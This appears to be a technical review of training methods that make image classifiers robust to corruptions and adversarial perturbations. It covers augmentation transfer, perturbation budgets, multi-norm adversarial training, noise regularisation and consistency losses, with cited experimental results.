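A list of changes to train against is far more useful if training on them also helps with changes not on the list. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, comparing networks with people. They degraded pictures in twelve ways: greyscale, swapped colours, low contrast, removal of coarse detail, removal of fine detail (blur), two manipulations of the wave patterns that make up an image, rotation, three distortions from a toolbox called Eidolon, and uniform noise. In each experiment, usually five or six people saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, then a patch of noise, and clicked on one of 16 categories such as "dog" or "truck". Three networks trained on ordinary ImageNet pictures did the same task.

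Across 82,880 human trials, people and networks were about equally good with the colour changes. People were slightly better with low contrast and the wave manipulations, and much better with noise, blur, loss of coarse detail, rotation and the Eidolon distortions. The networks also gave the same few answers more often as the pictures got worse. ResNet-152, for example, labelled almost every very noisy picture "bottle".

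Geirhos and colleagues then trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch on degraded pictures. Each network beat people by a wide margin on the distortion it had trained on. On other distortions it was sometimes slightly better than a network trained on ordinary colour pictures, and sometimes worse. The clearest failure involved uniform noise, which adds a random amount to every pixel, and salt-and-pepper noise, which turns randomly chosen pixels black or white. Both look like grain to a person, but a network trained on one scored close to the guessing rate of 6.25% on the other.

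Training on more kinds of change did not protect networks against a kind they had not seen. Networks that Geirhos and colleagues trained on eight conditions at once did well on all eight, but scored only 11% to 14% on a type of noise left out of training. A network trained on that noise scored above 70%.

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, found a partial rule behind such failures. Augmentation, which adds altered copies to the training data, helps with a corruption when some of the copies resemble it. For example, networks trained on overlaid copies of a picture, each slightly shifted, became much better at handling motion blur because the overlay looks like blur, while networks trained on colour changes did not.

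To measure resemblance, Mintun and colleagues describe each alteration $t$ by the average change $f(t)$ that it causes in the last hidden layer of a standard network. The distance between a set of sampled augmentations $A$ and a corruption $c$ is then

$$d(A,c) = \min_{a\in A}\big\|f(a)-\mathbb{E}_{c}[f(c)]\big\|$$

The measure uses the distance from a corruption to the nearest augmentation because a few similar training examples are enough to keep the error low. When networks were trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, their error on impulse noise stayed low until its share of the mixture was almost zero. Across 512 combinations of nine basic edits, the distance had a rank correlation above 0.6 with the error for 12 of the 15 corruption types.

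They then built ten new corruptions that differ from those in ImageNet-C, at strengths that give a plainly trained ResNet-50 about the same error on both sets. The table shows how many percentage points each augmentation cut from the error on each set.

| Augmentation | ImageNet-C | Dissimilar corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment (a learned mix of standard edits) | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylized-ImageNet (pictures repainted in other styles) | 5.7 | 1.9 |
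| Patch Gaussian (noise in square patches) | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix (chains of edits laid over each other) | 8.9 | 5.3 |

Patch Gaussian kept an eighth of its gain, while AugMix and AutoAugment kept more than half of theirs. Variety therefore matters more than a good score on one benchmark. Mintun and colleagues recommend splitting corruption types as one would split data, using some for development and a dissimilar group for the final test.

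Zhang, Wang and Zhao (2025), in *AR2*, repaired trained networks for one corruption at a time, and the repairs rarely lowered accuracy on the other corruptions. Their method starts from a trained network and keeps clean pictures in the training, which may explain why they saw less harm than Geirhos and colleagues did. On CIFAR-10-C, the corrupted version of CIFAR-10, it cut the mean corruption error from 94.2 to 30.4, compared with 42.5 for AugMix. But the 30.4 is an average over 15 networks, each tested on the corruption it had trained on, while AugMix produces one general network.

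Siedel, Regmi and colleagues trained against a broad range of changes in *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025), using computer-generated images repainted in varied styles. They reached 93.54% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, but this is again the familiar benchmark, so the result is little evidence of robustness to dissimilar damage.

In the LAION-C experiments of Li and colleagues, a large pretrained network benefited greatly from training on the exact distortions. The experiments also showed that networks and people tend to make mistakes on different pictures. The agreement between their errors, beyond chance, ranged from 0 to 0.4, where 1 means identical errors. Two distortions that look alike to a developer may therefore affect a network quite differently.

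### Setting the budget

The strongest change in the set must leave the correct label intact, since otherwise training teaches wrong answers. The most direct check is to have people label altered pictures at several strengths and set the maximum strength below the point where their accuracy falls. In tests for *DecisionRobust* (2026), a benchmark for decision models that work with text and images, reduced resolution was the second most harmful image change for all five models before the labels were checked. After the check, it dropped below Gaussian noise for two of them, which suggests that some of the apparent failures were on pictures that no longer supported the label. Benchmark severities can't replace this check. Li and colleagues, for example, deliberately raised their strongest distortions until either people or a standard network did no better than guessing.

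The size of the perturbations a network must withstand sets the lower limit on the size to train against. In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, Hou and Liu (2026) trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 at five ℓ∞ budgets and attacked each network at all five with 20 steps of PGD. The table gives the accuracy in per cent.

| Training budget | No attack | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
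|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 95.1 | 57.9 | 8.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 1/255 | 93.1 | 86.8 | 76.8 | 51.0 | 20.5 |
| 2/255 | 91.1 | 85.8 | 79.3 | 61.4 | 28.7 |
| 4/255 | 88.5 | 83.9 | 78.6 | 65.5 | 36.6 |
| 8/255 | 84.1 | 80.3 | 75.8 | 65.7 | 43.1 |

Training at 1/255 lowers clean accuracy by only 2 points, but an attacker has no reason to stay within that limit if viewers would not notice changes of 8/255. Training at 8/255 lowers clean accuracy by 11 points. When the attacker's limit is uncertain, 4/255 is a reasonable compromise. Compared with training at 8/255, it gives accuracy 4.4 points higher on clean pictures and 6.5 points lower against the strongest attack.

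Hou and Liu also built a single network that takes the expected budget as an extra input. It scored 93.9% on clean pictures and 45.2% at 8/255, beating the specialist for that budget on both. But an operator must still guess the budget, and the method does not always work this well. With a larger network on Tiny-ImageNet, it scored 21.8% at 8/255, against 39.6% for the specialist.

A size limit also doesn't correspond to a particular severity of everyday damage. Sensor noise with a standard deviation of 5 levels moves about 11% of colour values by more than 8 levels, so almost every picture with this noise lies outside the 8/255 set. On a CIFAR-10 picture, the noise has an ℓ2 size of about 1.09, twice the usual budget. A developer who worries about both noise and attackers should specify each separately.

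### Several perturbation types at once

An attacker can use more than one type of change. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) generated an adversarial example of every type for each training picture, then trained either on all of them or only on the one with the highest loss. They measured union accuracy, which counts a picture only if the network classifies it correctly under every type of change.

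One experiment on CIFAR-10 combined an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 with an ℓ1 budget, which limits the sum of all changes and so allows a few large ones. A network trained only on ℓ∞ attacks had 71.0% accuracy against them, but its union accuracy, the share of pictures it classified correctly under both types of attack, was 16.4%. Training on whichever type was worse for each picture raised union accuracy to 61.1%. Results from networks trained separately on each type suggest that 66.2% would be possible if the two goals did not conflict.

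Training against two kinds of change at once can reduce accuracy more on one kind than on the other. On MNIST, a network trained against both ℓ∞ changes and small rotations and shifts scored 89.6% on ℓ∞ changes and 85.6% on rotations and shifts, while networks trained against only one kind scored 91.4% and 94.6% respectively.

Tramèr and Boneh prove that the conflict is unavoidable for some data. Suppose one input is usually +1 for one class and −1 for the other, while 3,072 weaker inputs average only +0.054 or −0.054, depending on the class, with a standard deviation of 1. The sign of the weak inputs' sum gives the correct class 99.9% of the time. An ℓ∞ change of 0.108 reverses the averages of all the weak inputs but barely changes the strong one. An ℓ1 change of 2 reverses the strong input but barely changes the sum of the weak ones, which is typically about 166 in size. A classifier that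 relies on either kind of input resists one attack but fails against the other, and no classifier can have an average error below 50% across the two.

Training can also hide the conflict. On MNIST, networks trained on ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks learned to ignore pixel values below a threshold. An ℓ∞ attack cannot raise a black pixel past the threshold. ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks can, but the gradient for that pixel is zero until it crosses. Because of this gradient masking, PGD found few errors, but attacks that use no gradients cut the accuracy to about 50%.

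A network with high union accuracy can still be vulnerable to attacks that mix types of change. When an attacker could combine ℓ∞ changes with rotations and shifts under a shared budget, accuracy fell from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST.

Later methods have improved union accuracy. *RAMP* (2024) reports 53.3% on CIFAR-10 and 29.1% on ImageNet against all three norms. *S2O* (2026) reports new best results, but at two other combinations of budgets, so the figures are hard to compare.

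Researchers disagree about how far protection against size-limited attacks extends to other kinds. *TaFD* (2026) describes this transfer as rare. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, found more of it among 21 attacks, including adversarial versions of snow, fog, blur and JPEG compression. They started from a CIFAR-10 network that already resisted ℓ∞ attacks, trained it briefly against one attack at a time, and measured the effect on the others. Training against size-limited attacks helped with most of the weather-like and blur-like ones, but training against most of these made the network less robust to size-limited attacks. A developer who adds weather last may therefore undo earlier protection.

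Training on every attack at every step avoids this, but the computation grows with the number of attacks. Wang and colleagues choose one attack per step, favouring those that have recently lowered the loss across all types while still trying neglected ones. They report better overall robustness with little computation.

### An outdoor camera from start to finish

Suppose an operator wants a network to sort frames from an outdoor camera into people, vehicles, animals and empty scenes.

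1. **Count the damage.** The operator samples stored frames from all seasons and finds, say, that 30% are clean and 70% show rain, blur or heavy compression.
2. **Find the usable strengths.** People label simulated versions at five strengths, and the operator keeps those at which they still answer correctly. The list should include combinations, because a wet lens and compression occur together. In *DecisionRobust*, combining image changes caused more failures in all five models.
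3. **Hold some damage back.** The network trains on rain, blur, compression and a wide range of other edits. The operator tests it on snow and dirt on the lens, which it has not trained on.
4. **Ask what an attacker can touch.** Someone with access to the video stream can alter every pixel slightly, which calls for a size limit. Someone in the street with a printed sticker can alter a few pixels by any amount, and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 does not cover that.
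5. **Compare the costs.** Results from Spratling for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 can stand in until the operator has measurements from the camera. The attack is AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Training | Clean | Corrupted | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.5% | 74.6% | 0.0% |
| Random noise | 88.7% | 82.3% | 4.1% |
| PixMix (mixes pictures with fractals and altered copies) | 94.1% | 88.3% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training | 83.9% | 75.7% | 48.8% |

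With 30% clean and 70% damaged frames, PixMix averages 90.1% accuracy and adversarial training 78.1%. Adversarial training has the higher average only when attacks hit more than about 20% of the frames. But an intruder does not pick frames at random and may need only one wrong answer at the gate, so the average is a poor guide to security.

If nobody outside can tamper with the stream, the operator should choose the broad list and keep the 12 points. Otherwise, the operator should use adversarial training, include the weather damage throughout, and accept more everyday errors. Running both networks side by side is not a safe alternative, since Tramèr and Boneh warn that a pair of classifiers, each robust to one kind of change, may be robust to neither.

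The same reasoning leads from other threats to a family of training.

| Threat | Train against | Suitable family | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known everyday damage | A list at realistic strengths | Altered copies, often with a consistency loss | Damage unlike the list |
| Everyday damage of unknown kinds | Many dissimilar edits | Broad augmentation, ideally on a pretrained network | Deliberate attacks |
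| Small deliberate changes | The worst change within a size limit | Adversarial training | Larger or different changes |
| Small deliberate changes where the user needs proof | The same set, often with a smaller limit | Training for a proven guarantee | Inputs for which the proof fails |
| Several kinds of attack | The worst type for each input | Adversarial training on several types | Mixtures of types |
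| A new mix of familiar conditions | The worst mixture of groups | Distributionally robust training | Conditions missing from the data |
| Typos and rewording | Rewrites that keep the meaning | Altered texts with a consistency loss | Kinds of rewrite not in the training data |

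## Training on noisy and altered copies of the input

Developers who expect rain, blur and compression rather than attacks can train the network on altered copies of their existing training images, keeping the labels unchanged. Random noise is the oldest such alteration and the easiest to analyse.

### Input noise as a penalty on steep outputs

Bishop proved in 1995 that training on slightly noisy inputs is nearly the same as standard training with an added penalty on the input gradient. The derivation is short for a network with one output $f(x)$, a target $y$ and the squared loss $(f(x)-y)^2$. Add to each input value an independent random number with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, and let $\xi$ be the list of these numbers. If the noise is small, the output becomes approximately

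$$f(x+\xi)\approx f(x)+\xi^\top\nabla f(x)+\tfrac12\,\xi^\top H\,\xi$$

Here $\nabla f$ is the input gradient of the output, and the matrix $H$ holds the second derivatives, which describe how the output curves. Now subtract $y$, square, and average over the noise. Terms with a single noise value average to zero because the noise is as often positive as negative, and so do products of two different noise values. The square of each noise value averages $\sigma^2$. Leaving out smaller terms,

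$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+\xi)-y)^2\big]\approx (f(x)-y)^2+\sigma^2\|\nabla f(x)\|^2+\sigma^2\,(f(x)-y)\,\mathrm{tr}\,H$$

The last term multiplies the curvature by the network's error. If the network has learned to output the average target for each input, its errors average to zero, and so does the term. Training then minimises the usual loss plus $\sigma^2$ times the squared length of the input gradient. For a linear unit, this result is exact at any noise level because the curvature is zero. The gradient is the weight vector, so noise adds $\sigma^2$ times the sum of the squared weights to the loss.

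The invented cat and dog problem, with one robust and one fragile input, shows the effect of this penalty. Noise adds $\sigma^2$ to the variance of both inputs. This is small compared with the robust input's variance of 1 but large compared with the fragile input's variance of 0.0025, so the best classifier for noisy copies puts more weight on the robust input.

| Noise in training ($\sigma$) | Weight on the fragile input, relative to the robust one | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under an ℓ2 attack of 0.2 |
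|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 98.7% | 9.0% |
| 0.2 | 2.4 | 89.2% | 76.1% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 84.6% | 79.3% |

At the moderate noise level, the classifier loses 9.5 points of clean accuracy but gains 67 points under attack. It has only two inputs, so noise of 0.2 per input is about as large as the attack. Noise gives far less protection against attacks on photographs, which have thousands of inputs.

Classifiers are usually trained with cross-entropy, which changes the penalty. With two labels, a score $f(x)$ and a probability $p$ for the correct label, the gradient term becomes $\tfrac12\sigma^2\,p(1-p)\,\|\nabla f(x)\|^2$. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 when $p = 0.5$ and about 0.01 when $p = 0.99$. Training with small noise therefore penalises the gradient less as the network becomes more confident, even though the gradient may still be steep.

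### Penalising the gradient directly

A developer can also write the penalty into the loss and leave the noise out. Drucker and LeCun did this in 1992, mainly to improve ordinary generalisation, by minimising

$$L(\theta,x,y)+\lambda\,\|\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\|^2$$

The penalty contains a gradient, so training has to differentiate that gradient. Double backpropagation does this by running one backward pass from the loss to the input, treating that pass as an extension of the network, and running a second backward pass through the whole. Ross and Doshi-Velez revived the method in 2018 as a defence against adversarial examples. In 2019 Finlay and Oberman reduced the computation by replacing the second derivative with a measured difference. Their version takes a small step in the direction of the gradient, measures how much the loss rises, and penalises the rise.

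For a very small ℓ2 budget $\varepsilon$, the worst change to the input raises the loss by about $\varepsilon\|\nabla_x L\|$, so penalising the gradient limits the damage an attacker can do. But the penalty controls the gradient only at the training picture itself, and in a ReLU network the gradient can change each time the input crosses into another linear region within the budget. Many researchers therefore considered gradient penalties much inferior to adversarial training. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba found in 2024 that the result depends heavily on the activation function. With vision transformers that use smooth activations, a gradient penalty on clean pictures alone gave 52% accuracy under attack on ImageNet, against 56% for adversarial training, and took about 60% as much computation.

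### How much noise, and which noise

Training with too much noise makes a network underfit. In the simplest case, a linear unit has to reproduce a single input with variance 1. The correct weight is 1, but a unit trained only on inputs with added noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ learns the weight $1/(1+\sigma^2)$, which is 0.8 at $\sigma=0.5$. Its outputs on clean inputs are 20% too small, and more data does not help, because 0.8 is the best weight for noisy inputs. If half of the training inputs are clean, the weight rises to 0.89. A deep network can do better than a linear unit if its training data include clean pictures, because it can then learn to recognise whether a picture is noisy and respond accordingly.

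Rusak and colleagues (2020) built on this by keeping half of each batch clean and tuning the strength of the noise on the other half. Training with simple Gaussian noise this way raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C from about 39% to about 49% and left clean accuracy almost unchanged at about 76%. Three of the 15 corruption types are noise, so some of that gain comes from testing on corruptions similar to those used in training.

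They then trained against noise chosen to be harmful. A second, very small network, the generator $g_\phi$, turns random numbers $z$ into noise, and the two networks compete:

$$\min_\theta\max_\phi\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\,z}\big[L(\theta,\,x+g_\phi(z),\,y)\big]$$

The generator learns to raise the classifier's loss while the classifier learns to lower it. Every noise pattern has a fixed total size, so the generator can't raise the loss by making the noise stronger. It generates the noise for each pixel separately, so it can't produce blotches or stripes. It can only change the distribution of the noise values, for example by spreading the change evenly or concentrating it in a few extreme pixels. Rusak and colleagues also reused noise from earlier versions of the generator to keep the classifier robust to it.

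Accuracy on ImageNet-C rose by about 2 more points, to roughly 51%, again with almost no loss on clean pictures. This small gain suggests that well-tuned Gaussian noise is already close to the worst noise of this kind. The generator is also a much weaker adversary than PGD, because it uses one distribution for all pictures, whereas PGD calculates a separate change for each.

### Asking for the same answer on both copies

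Noise training teaches a network to label damaged pictures correctly, while stability training, which Zheng, Song and colleagues introduced in 2016, teaches it to give the same output for a damaged picture as for the clean one.

1. Take a training picture $x$ with its label $y$, and make a copy $x'$ by adding Gaussian noise to every colour value.
2. Run both pictures through the network.
3. Calculate the ordinary loss on the clean picture only.
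4. Measure how far apart the two outputs are, and add this distance, multiplied by a weight $\alpha$.
5. Change the network's weights to lower the sum.

$$L(\theta,x,y)+\alpha\,D\big(f(x),f(x')\big)$$

The added term is a consistency loss. For classifiers, $D$ compares the two lists of probabilities. If $D$ is a squared distance and the noise is small, Bishop's calculation applies again, with the network's output on the clean input in place of the target. The average of $(f(x+\xi)-f(x))^2$ is about $\sigma^2\|\nabla f(x)\|^2$, which is the noise penalty without the curvature term. The developer now sets the strength of the penalty separately, through $\alpha$. The task loss uses only undamaged pictures, which avoids the direct cause of underfitting in the one-input example.

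Zheng and colleagues wanted image search to recognise compressed, resized or cropped copies of the same picture. On ImageNet, their network lost less accuracy than an ordinary one under heavy JPEG compression and kept its accuracy on the originals. Laermann and colleagues (2019) later found that stability training matched or beat plain augmentation on particular distortions and was less sensitive to the choice of settings.

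Liu and colleagues used a close relative of this method to fine-tune CLIP, which had lost between 1 and 9 points of ImageNet accuracy under nine common edits. Their loss needs no labels. Its first term pulls together the network's representations of a picture and its edited copy, and the second, with weight $\lambda$, keeps the representation of the clean picture close to what it was before fine-tuning. They trained for 50 passes over 20,000 ImageNet pictures, with JPEG compression as the only edit. The table shows the effect of $\lambda$. The radius measures how far the representations of edited copies spread, so a smaller radius means more stable representations.

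| Weight $\lambda$ on staying close to the original network | Radius | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.16% |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 66.61% |
| 1 | 0.06 | 67.99% |
| 5 | 0.07 | 68.31% |

The original network had a radius of 0.084 under JPEG compression and a clean accuracy of 68.4%. With $\lambda=0$, the network became almost perfectly stable but useless, because giving every picture nearly the same representation is the easiest way to minimise a consistency loss. At $\lambda=1$, the radius fell by about 29% and clean accuracy fell by 0.4 points.

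Liu and colleagues did not report the fine-tuned network's accuracy on edited pictures, which is what a user needs to know. They had found earlier that accuracy falls roughly linearly as the radius grows. The loss from JPEG compression would fall from 3.3 points to about 2.3 if it shrank in proportion to the radius. They also left open whether training on JPEG alone helps with frost or glass blur, which reduce accuracy far more.

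### AugMix and the variety of alterations

AugMix, published by Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues in 2019, replaces the noise with a variety of mild edits. It uses nine simple operations, such as rotating, shearing, shifting and reducing the number of colour levels, and excludes any that resemble the ImageNet-C test corruptions. For each picture, the method builds three chains of one to three random operations, blends the three results with random weights, and blends the mixture with the original. Including the original keeps the picture recognisable, whereas long chains without blending can damage it so badly that the label no longer fits.

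The method makes two such copies of each picture and applies the ordinary loss to the clean one. A consistency loss then compares the probabilities $p$, $p_1$ and $p_2$ that the network gives for the clean picture and the two copies with their average $M$:

$$L(\theta,x,y)+\frac{\lambda}{3}\Big[\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,M)+\mathrm{KL}(p_1\|\,M)+\mathrm{KL}(p_2\|\,M)\Big]$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one list of probabilities is from another. Suppose a network that classifies pictures as "cat" or "dog" gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 on the clean picture and 0.6 and 0.3 on the two copies. The average is 0.6, and the three predictions' divergences from the average have a mean of 0.137. Hendrycks and colleagues multiply this mean by $\lambda = 12$, which adds 1.64 to a clean loss of only 0.11. Training can therefore lower the total much more by making the three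 predictions agree than by raising the probability of "cat" on the clean picture.

In 2019 experiments with ResNet-50, AugMix cut the mean corruption error on ImageNet-C from 80.6 to 68.4. It also cut clean error slightly, from 23.9% to 22.4%, whereas methods that improve robustness usually reduce clean accuracy. This result made AugMix a standard baseline.

Yang and colleagues compare AugMix with other training methods and with their own, which modifies the network's filters. They found that internal features grow less stable from layer to layer, so they intervene at the start of the network. After each of the first five passes through the training data, their method gives the first stage clean and damaged versions of the same pictures and scores how similar its responses are. It saves the best-scoring version of the stage, with a bonus for later versions because they have learned more.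 It then keeps the more stable half of the filters, replaces the others with shuffled, flipped or transposed copies of the stable ones, and lets training continue as usual. The scoring takes 0.3 seconds per pass, compared with 2,294 seconds for the pass itself.

The table shows their figures for ImageNet, where lower corruption errors are better. The dissimilar corruptions are the ten that Mintun and colleagues designed to differ from those in ImageNet-C. Mixup trains on blends of two images, with their labels blended in the same proportions.

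| Training | Clean accuracy | Corruption error, ImageNet-C | Corruption error, dissimilar corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 75.7% | 76.7 | 79.4 |
| Mixup | 76.7% | 71.7 | 71.4 |
| AugMix | 76.2% | 72.8 | 74.8 |
| Stable filters | 74.5% | 72.4 | 78.2 |
| AugMix and stable filters | 74.9% | 68.1 | 75.4 |

AugMix gains less here than in the 2019 experiments, both because the ordinary network does better and because AugMix does worse, with an error of 72.8 instead of 68.4. Selecting stable filters matches AugMix on ImageNet-C, but it lowers clean accuracy by 1.2 points and helps little with dissimilar corruptions. Combining the two methods lowers the ImageNet-C error by another 4.7 but slightly raises the error on dissimilar corruptions. Yang and colleagues acknowledge a consistent trade-off with clean accuracy, since the filters that stay stable under corruption may not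 be the most informative on clean images.

On street scenes with artificial corruptions, selecting stable filters raised the scores of eight pixel-labelling models by 2.3 to 6.3 points. On real driving footage in fog, rain, snow and darkness, the scores of six models changed by −0.3 to +3.8 points, with an average gain of about 0.9. Developers should therefore expect much smaller gains from such a method in real driving conditions than on a corruption benchmark.

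### Filling the space around each training picture

Developers have mostly found good augmentations by trial and error. ZDNet Korea (2026) reports that a team led by Yoon Sung-whan at the South Korean university UNIST has proved a condition under which augmentation improves robustness. The condition, which the team calls proximal-support augmentation, is that the altered copies densely fill the region immediately around each original picture. The proof first shows that changes to the data correspond to changes to the network's weights. It then shows that this kind of augmentation flattens the loss as a function of the weights, so that small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. Researchers have long associated this flatness with better performance on unfamiliar data.

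A single multiplication shows how the two kinds of change correspond. With a weight of 2 and an input of 3, the output is 6. Raising the input to 3.3 gives 6.6, and so does leaving the input at 3 and raising the weight to 2.2. For a whole first layer with weight matrix $W$, an input change $\delta$ has the same effect as the weight change

$$\Delta W=\frac{W\delta\,x^\top}{\|x\|^2}$$

because $(W+\Delta W)\,x=W(x+\delta)$. A network that has a low loss on every small alteration of a picture therefore also has a low loss on that picture under a whole range of small weight changes. The density matters because gaps in the coverage leave some of these weight changes unconstrained. Copies rotated by exactly 90 degrees, for instance, say nothing about a rotation of 3 degrees. The equivalence also differs from picture to picture, since $\Delta W$ depends on $x$, so turning it into a statement about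 the whole dataset takes more work.

In the team's experiments, augmentations that met the condition gave far better robustness than those that did not. Developers can therefore use the condition to rule out poor augmentations before training. But it applies only to small changes to each picture, and heavy fog changes a picture a great deal. For such large changes, the resemblance that Mintun and colleagues measured remains the better guide.

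### Raising the quality of the pictures in stages

The order in which a network sees altered pictures may matter too. Newborn babies see blurred, low-contrast images with little colour, and their vision sharpens over years. In *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues describe a training schedule based on measurements of this development, which they call a developmental visual diet. The network first sees pictures with low acuity, contrast and colour, which then improve along the human curves until the pictures are normal. Lu and colleagues report that the resulting networks rely more on the shapes of objects, lose less accuracy under corruptions and resist attacks better than conventionally trained ones. They also report that these networks outperform much larger models trained on far more data.

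Part of the gain on corruptions probably comes from the networks having seen similar changes in training, because blur and low contrast are among the standard test corruptions. *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur* (2024) supports this explanation. Networks trained on strongly blurred pictures had the highest overall robustness on ImageNet-C of the versions compared and relied more on shape, although their training did not imitate human development. The benefit was about the same in a recurrent network, which processes a picture repeatedly, and in an ordinary network with the same number of processing steps.

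### Noise inside the network

Training can also add noise between the layers. Let $g$ be the gradient of the output with respect to the values of one layer, and let $C$ be the covariance matrix of the noise added to those values. The same averaging as before then gives the penalty $g^\top C g$. The choice of $C$ therefore determines the directions in which the penalty encourages the output to be flat.

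Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, train a small network on Fashion-MNIST, record how one layer's values change when the pictures are altered, and use the covariance of those changes as $C$. They then add random noise with covariance $C$ to the layer, freeze everything up to it, and retrain the later layers on clean pictures. The noise is strongest in the directions in which the alteration moves the layer's values most.

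An invented layer with two values shows why this helps. Suppose blur changes the first value with a variance of 1 and the second with a variance of 0.01, and the output has slopes of 0.5 and 3 with respect to them. Noise shaped like the blur gives a penalty of 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.34. Shapeless noise, which splits the same total variance equally between the two values, gives 4.67, nearly all of it from the second value. Training with shapeless noise would therefore push the network to use the second value less, even though that value is useful and blur hardly changes it.

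The table shows some of Preble and colleagues' results, with each network tested on the alteration that had shaped its noise. AutoPGD is a version of PGD that sets its own step size, and the attack budget is 0.16 on the 0 to 1 scale.

| Alteration | No noise | Shapeless noise | Shaped noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | 30% | 29% | 64% |
| Rotation | 28% | 30% | 63% |
| Brightness | 57% | 44% | 84% |
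| Gaussian noise | 59% | 62% | 82% |
| Elastic distortion | 79% | 79% | 77% |
| AutoPGD | 0% | 4% | 33% |

The paper's text gives 55% for shaped noise at almost the same AutoPGD strength, but the 33% fits better with its results for weaker and stronger attacks.

Noise added inside the network and shaped by motion blur, rotation or an obstruction gave little or no help against other everyday alterations. Geirhos and colleagues found the same failure to transfer with altered pictures. Noise shaped by one gradient-based attack, however, worked against others. The best noise strength depends on the type of perturbation. Raising the variance from 0.5 to 2 per value lifted accuracy under AutoPGD at a budget of 0.1 from 45% to 55%, but lowered it under moderate motion blur from 70% to 64%. Stronger noise always reduced accuracy on clean inputs. The method also helped a small vision transformer on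 CIFAR-10, but Preble and colleagues tested that model only against attacks. They describe the whole method as a proof of concept.

In October 2026, idw's press notice *Brain research* (2026) announced that randomness makes artificial vision more reliable. Antonino Greco and Markus Siegel in Tübingen, with three co-authors, had published the work in the journal *Patterns*. The experiments are already in a preprint by Greco, D’Alessandro and colleagues (2025), *Sensory Robustness through Top-Down Feedback and Neural Stochasticity in Recurrent Vision Models*. They test whether feedback connections, which run from a network's higher layers back to its lower ones, make vision more robust. Such connections are abundant in the brain but rare in artificial networks.

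Greco and colleagues trained small recurrent networks on CIFAR-10. Each network processes an image ten times in a row and classifies it each time. Half of the networks had feedback and half did not, and both types had about 1.6 million weights. Within each type, half were trained with dropout, which switches off a random half of the units at each step. The study used ten networks of each of the four kinds to reduce the effect of differences between individual networks. None were trained on damaged images. All four kinds reached about 70% accuracy on clean images, and those without feedback did slightly better.

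Feedback made the networks less accurate on pictures with strong pixel noise, unless they also had dropout, in which case it made them more accurate. The networks with both features did best on these pictures and under adversarial changes. Greco and colleagues suggest that dropout stops units from depending on one another, while feedback steadies the activity of the whole layer.

A post about the published version, Maier (2026), *Feedback Needs Noise*, describes two checks that narrow the conclusion. Switching units off during testing as well as training lowered every network's accuracy, so the benefit comes from learning under dropout. When Greco and colleagues replaced dropout with added Gaussian noise, the networks were less robust and feedback gave no advantage. The press notice's term "randomness" is therefore too broad. One possible reason for the difference is that dropout removes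 a unit's whole signal, however strong it is, whereas a network can reduce the effect of added noise of a fixed size by making its signals larger.

The tests were also fairly easy for these networks. The pixel noise changed at each of the ten looks, so a recurrent network could average it out. Simple averaging would reduce a standard deviation of 0.8 to about 0.25. The attack was FGSM using gradients from a separate two-layer network, which is much weaker than PGD using the tested network's own gradients. The study shows that dropout and feedback interact, but not how well such a network would withstand a strong attack.

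### Why altered copies do little against attacks

Noise training lowers the slope of the output with respect to the input. Attacks rely on that slope, so noise training should also give some protection against them. The protection is small because chosen changes add up across the inputs while random ones mostly cancel, as in the linear unit. With pixels scaled from 0 (black) to 1 (white), an ℓ∞ change of 8/255 to a CIFAR-10 picture can move the output about 17 times as far as typical noise with $\sigma=0.1$. Random noise would need a standard deviation of 1.74 to have the same effect, and that much noise would make any picture unrecognisable.

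In Spratling's comparison on CIFAR-10, training with random noise left accuracy under AutoAttack at 4.1%, and PixMix, a relative of AugMix, left it at 0%. A consistency loss on random edits has the same limitation, because the network only learns to give consistent outputs on the copies drawn during training, and almost none of those lie in the direction an attacker would choose.

Networks that add noise while in use can seem more robust to attack than they are. The noise slightly changes the gradient each time an attacker calculates it, so an attack that relies on one draw follows a partly random direction. Averaging the gradient over many draws removes most of this randomness, and a tester who skips that step will overestimate the network's robustness. Noise during use is more reliable in randomised smoothing, where a vote over many noisy copies of the input supports a proof of robustness.

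Even in a favourable test, against PGD with a budget of 0.1 on Fashion-MNIST, a network trained with the best version of Preble and colleagues' shaped noise kept only 57% accuracy. The same kind of network kept 74% when 80% of its training pictures were adversarial examples.

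## Adversarial training

Adversarial training replaces the random alterations of noise training with the most harmful ones that an attack can find. The attack runs again for every batch, because each update to the weights changes which alterations are harmful. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks this way in 2014 with FGSM, their attack that computes a single gradient. Most later work builds on the version of the method by Mądry and colleagues.

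### A maximum inside a minimum

The objective contains two nested problems:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

The inner maximization is the attack, a search for the permitted change that raises the loss most while the weights stay fixed. The outer minimization is ordinary training on the loss after the attack. If the maximum loss for a picture is below 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), the correct label keeps a probability above one half under every permitted change, so the network still classifies the picture correctly. A low loss under PGD does not prove this, because PGD may miss the true maximum.

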